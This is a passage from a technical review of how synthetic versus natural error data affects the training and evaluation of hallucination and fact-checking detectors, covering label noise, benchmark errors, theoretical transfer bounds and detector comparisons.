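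Training data can also contain either synthetic or natural errors. FactCC's swapped names and the prompted claims in Auto-GDA are synthetic, while TrueTeacher's summaries contain natural errors, many of them from very weak summarisers. Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. They base this on how the benchmarks are built and don't measure it.

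### Prompted errors are easier to learn

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately on three question-answering datasets and tested each version on held-out examples from the same dataset. In HaluEval, GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. The other two, RAGTruth's questions and a new dataset called TRIVIA+, contain errors that models made without being asked to.

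TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model left unnamed for legal reasons. The evidence averages 9,300 characters, with a maximum of 94,000. Chen and colleagues chose questions for which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with the known correct one, to give annotators more errors to find. This arguably makes the dataset semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's definition. Up to six annotators labelled each sentence, and 35% of the answers contained at least one unsupported sentence.

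The table compares the fine-tuned detectors with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted but not fine-tuned. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsupported with the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned, F1 | Fine-tuned, ROC-AUC | Claude, F1 | Claude, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (prompted errors) | 99.6% | 0.999 | 82.5% | 0.815 |
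| RAGTruth questions | 67.1% | 0.871 | 61.7% | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | 66.3% | 0.777 | 69.4% | 0.766 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the difference between the datasets. Half of HaluEval's answers are unsupported, compared with about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers, and F1 tends to be lower when errors are rare. If half of the answers in every dataset were unsupported, the same detectors would have F1 scores of about 78% on RAGTruth and 75% on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test data, which slightly raises the fine-tuned detectors' scores. ROC-AUC avoids both problems and still shows a large gap.

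These results show that prompted errors are easier to recognise after training on similar ones. Each detector was tested only on its own dataset, so the results don't show how well one trained on HaluEval would detect natural errors.

Claude's scores suggest why HaluEval was so easy for the trained Mistral detector. Without any training on these datasets, Claude had nearly the same ROC-AUC on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, so the prompted errors were no easier to find by comparing the answer with the evidence. Mistral was trained on thousands of these errors and had probably learned what GPT-3.5's deliberate mistakes look like. This was possible because GPT-3.5 wrote only the wrong answers in HaluEval, while the right ones come from HotpotQA. However, Claude and Mistral are very different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

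Errors that a model was prompted to write can still be good training data for detecting natural ones. In Auto-GDA, DeBERTa trained only on synthetic claims reached a ROC-AUC of 0.867 on RAGTruth's questions, about the same as the Mistral model here, which was trained on human labels. Auto-GDA's generator wrote both the supported and the unsupported claims and imitated real answers about the same evidence, so DeBERTa could rely less on superficial differences between the two kinds of claim.

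Natural data also contains shortcuts. In TRIVIA+, 50% of the answers to questions from DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over paragraphs, are unsupported, compared with 14% of the answers about COVID-19. A detector that used only the source dataset of each question would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.66. One that used only the identity of the model that wrote the answer would reach about 0.62, because the commercial model made far fewer errors than the other two. The fine-tuned detector's 0.777 may therefore come partly from recognising the type of question or the model that wrote the answer.

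The fine-tuned detector was particularly weak on long evidence. Its F1 fell from 72.5% when the evidence was shorter than 1,000 characters to 50.4% when it was longer than 5,000. Claude's fell less, from 71.2% to 62.1%. One likely reason for the detector's larger drop is that Chen and colleagues had to leave out the longest 16% of the training examples. Synthetic training sets with short evidence could easily cause the same problem.

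### Wrong labels in training and testing

TRIVIA+ also comes with four sets of deliberately imperfect labels:

- **Weak supervision:** a language model judges each answer, and about 75% of its labels are correct.
- **Dissenting worker:** one or more annotators' labels replace the final ones wherever they disagree.
- **Dissenting label:** labels from annotators who disagreed with the majority replace some of the final labels at random.
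- **Random flip:** a program reverses labels at random.

The last three have 15% wrong labels. With random flips, every example is equally likely to have a wrong label. In the other sets, confusing answers are more likely to be mislabeled, because people and models make more mistakes on them. A teacher model's errors are also more common on confusing answers.

Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral detector on each set and tested it on the clean labels:

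| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Weak supervision | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Dissenting worker | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| Dissenting label | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Random flip | 63.1% | 73.2% |

In the table, random flips lowered F1 as much as any other scheme, and the paper's discussion of the experiment reports no significant difference between random noise and noise tied to the example. These results don't support the introduction's claim that tied noise hinders detection significantly and random noise doesn't. Only the tied noise lowered accuracy, but accuracy is a less reliable guide because the thresholds were set to maximise F1. The test set has only 645 answers, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

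Tied noise may still be worse in general, because a teacher's consistent mistakes don't average out. The paper cites earlier research on text classification that found BERT robust to random noise but not to noise from weak supervision.

Wrong labels did much more damage in the test set. With three examples in its prompt, Claude had an F1 of 69.2% when the test labels came from people and 92.9% when they came from the language-model judge. The fine-tuned detector's F1 rose only from 66.3% to 70.8%. Labels from a model favour detectors that make the same mistakes as that model. A developer who sets aside part of a teacher-labelled dataset for testing is therefore likely to overestimate the student, and will overestimate the teacher even more.

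### Changing the model that writes the errors

If a detector has only learned the patterns in one model's errors, it should do worse on errors written by another model. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on peer reviews of scientific papers. The reviewed paper is the evidence, and the reviewer's statements about it are the claims. Opinions about the paper's quality don't count as errors.

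The pipeline starts with human-written reviews for two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Several language models draft a detailed tree of error types, such as wrong numbers and misattributed results, and experts merge overlapping types. Qwen3-32B then rewrites individual sentences to introduce a specified type of error. A final check discards any rewrite that keeps the original meaning.

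Qwen3-32B correctly classified 63% of the NeurIPS reviews with only a prompt and 90% after fine-tuning on this data. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 58%. Four existing verification tools did little better than chance on whole reviews.

Lin and colleagues then had Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B write the errors for new test sets. The fine-tuned detector's F1 on whole reviews fell by one to two points with Mistral's errors and rose by up to two points with Llama's. It also did nearly as well when trained on reviews from one conference and tested on reviews from the other. The detector therefore hadn't just learned to recognise Qwen's style or the conventions of one conference.

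This test can't rule out another shortcut, which is recognising machine-edited text, whichever model edited it. In every version, a language model wrote the false sentences and people wrote the true ones. If the pipeline had kept the rewrites that preserved the original meaning as examples of true sentences, both labels would have included machine-edited text. Auto-GDA's paraphrases have this advantage because it edits both supported and unsupported claims.

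### What 20 natural errors can show

Two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 reviews with mistakes the reviewers had made themselves. The fine-tuned detectors had trained only on ICLR reviews with injected errors. Looking for signs of machine editing shouldn't help them detect the reviewers' own mistakes.

| Detector | Reviews with errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | False positive rate |
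|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 0.3% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 cases, while a detector that flagged 22.1% of reviews at random would find four or five. But 20 cases are too few to give a precise detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to 83%.

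The 20 errors are also not enough to tell good detectors apart. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B helped it find only one more error, and GPT-OSS-120B found all 20 without fine-tuning. Claude missed three that the fine-tuned model found, but if the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same model about a quarter of the time.

The false positive rates are much more reliable because they come from 1,141 reviews. Fine-tuning cut both Qwen models' false alarms by at least a quarter without lowering the number of errors they found, so it did more than make them flag fewer reviews. But only about 7% of the reviews that the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged contained a known error, compared with 17 of the 20 (85%) that Claude flagged. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first screen, which would leave a person or a stronger model 272 reviews to check instead of 1,161.

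Fine-tuning helped much less with natural errors than with injected ones. Training on ICLR data raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on NeurIPS reviews with injected errors from 63% to 86%. On natural errors, balanced accuracy rose from 83% to 89%, and a good part of that gain came from detecting one more error. The smaller gain is consistent with the detector having partly learned to spot machine-edited sentences, but there was also less room for improvement on natural errors.

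The natural errors seem to have been easier to detect. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B flagged 95% of the reviews with natural errors but 61% of those with injected ones. The experts could list only the mistakes they noticed, so subtle ones may remain among the 1,141 supposedly clean reviews, and some of the false alarms could be correct.

In a separate check, annotators examined 200 passages that a fine-tuned detector had flagged in a larger set of reviews, and confirmed 11 errors. One reviewer had written that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another had described a method as minimising a quantity that it maximises. Some of the false alarms were fair summaries of exaggerated claims in the papers.

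All of these mistakes were made by reviewers, who get tired or skim. The test shows that training on injected errors can carry over to one kind of natural error. Language models may make different kinds of errors, so the test doesn't show how well the same detector would check their answers.

### When training on synthetic data provably works

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) approach the question mathematically in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* Like Leemann and colleagues, they assume covariate shift, meaning that the same rule sets the labels in real and synthetic data. This excludes label drift, so the results apply only to synthetic data with sound labels.

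The good case is when the synthetic data covers everything that occurs in reality. Suppose no kind of example is more than W times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data. Let E be the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. Then

E_real ≤ W × E_synthetic

because each kind of mistake can be at most W times as frequent in reality. If W is 10 and the classifier is one percentage point above the minimum on synthetic data, it is at most ten points above the minimum on real data.

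Odunlami and colleagues use this kind of argument to derive a bound that depends on the number of training examples, n. With high probability,

E_real ≤ C × √(ε + k/√n)

where ε measures how far the best available model is from the true rule, k depends on the complexity of the model class, and C depends on W. If ε is negligible, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. If W has no upper limit but very large ratios are rare enough, a similar bound holds, but it shrinks more slowly.

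A classifier can do well on synthetic data and still fail on kinds of real examples that the data lacks. Suppose a generator writes only claims that one sentence can support, but real answers often combine two. A flexible enough class of models then includes a classifier that is almost perfect on the synthetic claims but wrong about nearly every claim that combines two sentences. No amount of data from this generator can reveal those errors, because it contains no such claims. This remains true even if the real and synthetic examples are very close by standard measures of distance.

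A guarantee is still possible if neither the classifier nor the true rule can change abruptly. Let f(x) be the classifier's log-odds for an example x, which are positive if it predicts "supported" and negative if it predicts "unsupported". Let f*(x) be the true log-odds, and let L and L* be the fastest rates at which f and f* can change with distance. Around every synthetic example that the classifier gets right, there is a safe zone with the radius

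r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L* )

Within this distance, neither the prediction nor the correct label can change, so the classifier is right about every real example in the zone. E_real is therefore at most the share of real examples outside all the safe zones.

This condition is hard to meet in fact checking. Changing "240 people" to "420 people" barely alters a sentence but reverses its label. The true rule therefore changes very quickly, so L* is large and the safe zones are tiny. The condition also shows why pairs of similar claims with different labels are useful, since the classifier can learn from them where the label changes.

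These theorems describe the worst case, which ordinary training seldom produces. Odunlami and colleagues had four image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears. By training on real images with reversed labels, they produced a classifier with an error rate of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. But when they trained 90 architectures normally on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on synthetic images usually had lower error on real ones too. For one generator, synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in real error. They ran no experiments on text.

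They also suggest training a classifier to tell real examples from synthetic ones, as a rough test for missing coverage. If it can separate them perfectly, the two don't overlap. In their experiments the classifier separated them nearly perfectly, even though many of the generated images looked like photographs. A developer could use the same test to compare logged answers with synthetic claims. A high score would be a warning, though it might reflect a harmless difference, such as punctuation.

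They also recommend using far more synthetic examples than one would real ones. That makes sense when each new example is drawn independently, but it helps less once a generator starts repeating itself, as Leemann and colleagues' did.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Tests on natural errors depend on human labels, some of which are wrong. When Seo and colleagues corrected the labeling errors they found in 14 benchmarks and removed the ambiguous examples, the ranking of the nine tested models changed. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model fell from second to fifth, although its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4, and moved from third to second.

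The correction may have favoured large language models somewhat, because four of them flagged the suspect labels, and wrong labels that all four agreed with stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other models with similar training probably still benefited.

MiniCheck had the highest score on the ambiguous examples, 30.9, more than three times o1's. It may have learned labelling conventions similar to the benchmarks'. If so, removing the ambiguous examples took away an advantage that had little to do with checking facts.

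The corrected set also shows where small classifiers are weakest. On ordinary claims from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck came within a few points of the best model, which was o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. It was much further behind on claims that require several steps of reasoning:

| Model | LLM-AggreFact | HoVer | CoverBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with examples | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
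| MiniCheck, 7B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 75.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| The same, plus synthetic multi-hop data | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |

The figures are macro F1. HoVer contains claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench includes claims about tables and other structured data.

Llama 3.1 405B generated the synthetic data in the last row. The model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, generated a question about it, and answered the question using another article. For the fact "Computers can execute programs", for example, the question was what a program is. After several rounds, the model combined the facts into a claim that needed all of the articles to support it. The method made unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the claim.

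About 25,000 of these examples raised the score by 5.4 points on HoVer and 7.5 on CoverBench without lowering it elsewhere. HoVer also combines facts from Wikipedia, so some improvement there is unsurprising, and the gain on CoverBench is better evidence that the model learned something general. But the score on LLM-AggreFact, which has most of the natural errors, rose by only 0.3 points. The synthetic data improved the model's reasoning but did not noticeably help it find ordinary mistakes in model outputs.

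### How small classifiers compare with newer language models

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, offer a more recent comparison across six tasks, from question answering to translation. Their benchmark combines 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people marked the hallucinated words. These are F1 scores for finding sentences with hallucinations, in percent:

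| Detector | Training data | Questions with evidence | Structured data | Summaries | Biographies | Mean of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7B | synthetic | 46.6 | 49.2 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 63.2 |
| FAVA | synthetic | 70.1 | 26.8 | 57.2 | 43.5 | 54.0 |
| PsiloQA | semi-natural | 9.4 | 21.4 | 59.9 | 75.4 | 48.4 |
| LettuceDetect | human labels | 84.2 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 34.2 | 63.8 |
| RAGTruth model | human labels | 86.9 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
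| GPT-5-mini, prompted | none for this task | 61.0 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

GPT-5-mini had the best average and the most even results. The two detectors trained on human labels were well ahead on questions with evidence and on structured data, but the test examples for both tasks come from RAGTruth, which also supplied the detectors' training data. The RAGTruth model scored 84.5 on summaries from RAGTruth but only 34.9 on summaries from another dataset, FaithBench, slightly below MiniCheck's 37.8. Small detectors in general therefore transfer poorly to new data, even when they are trained on human labels.

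One cause is that detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. In PsiloQA's training set, 96% of the examples contain hallucinations, and its detector flags far too much in datasets where errors are rare. The RAGTruth model flags too few errors in summaries, because errors were rare in its training data. Huang and Lane conclude that training data should reflect how common errors will be in use, and that balancing the two labels isn't enough. A developer who samples the two labels with equal probability, as Auto-GDA does, should at least adjust the detector's threshold afterwards.

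This benchmark also has noisy labels. GPT-5-mini completely missed about a quarter of the marked passages. GPT-5.4 reviewed these misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Nobody checked its judgments, so the 64% is a rough estimate.

With only a prompt, the general-purpose 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 50.4 across these tasks when it answered directly and 63.1 when it reasoned first. The higher score is level with that of the larger, specialised MiniCheck model, but reasoning first may be too slow for a live filter.

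GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models. A smaller specialised model can still perform about as well as a much more expensive one, at least on RAGTruth, where Perplexity's decision model matched GPT-6 Sol in an October 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues.
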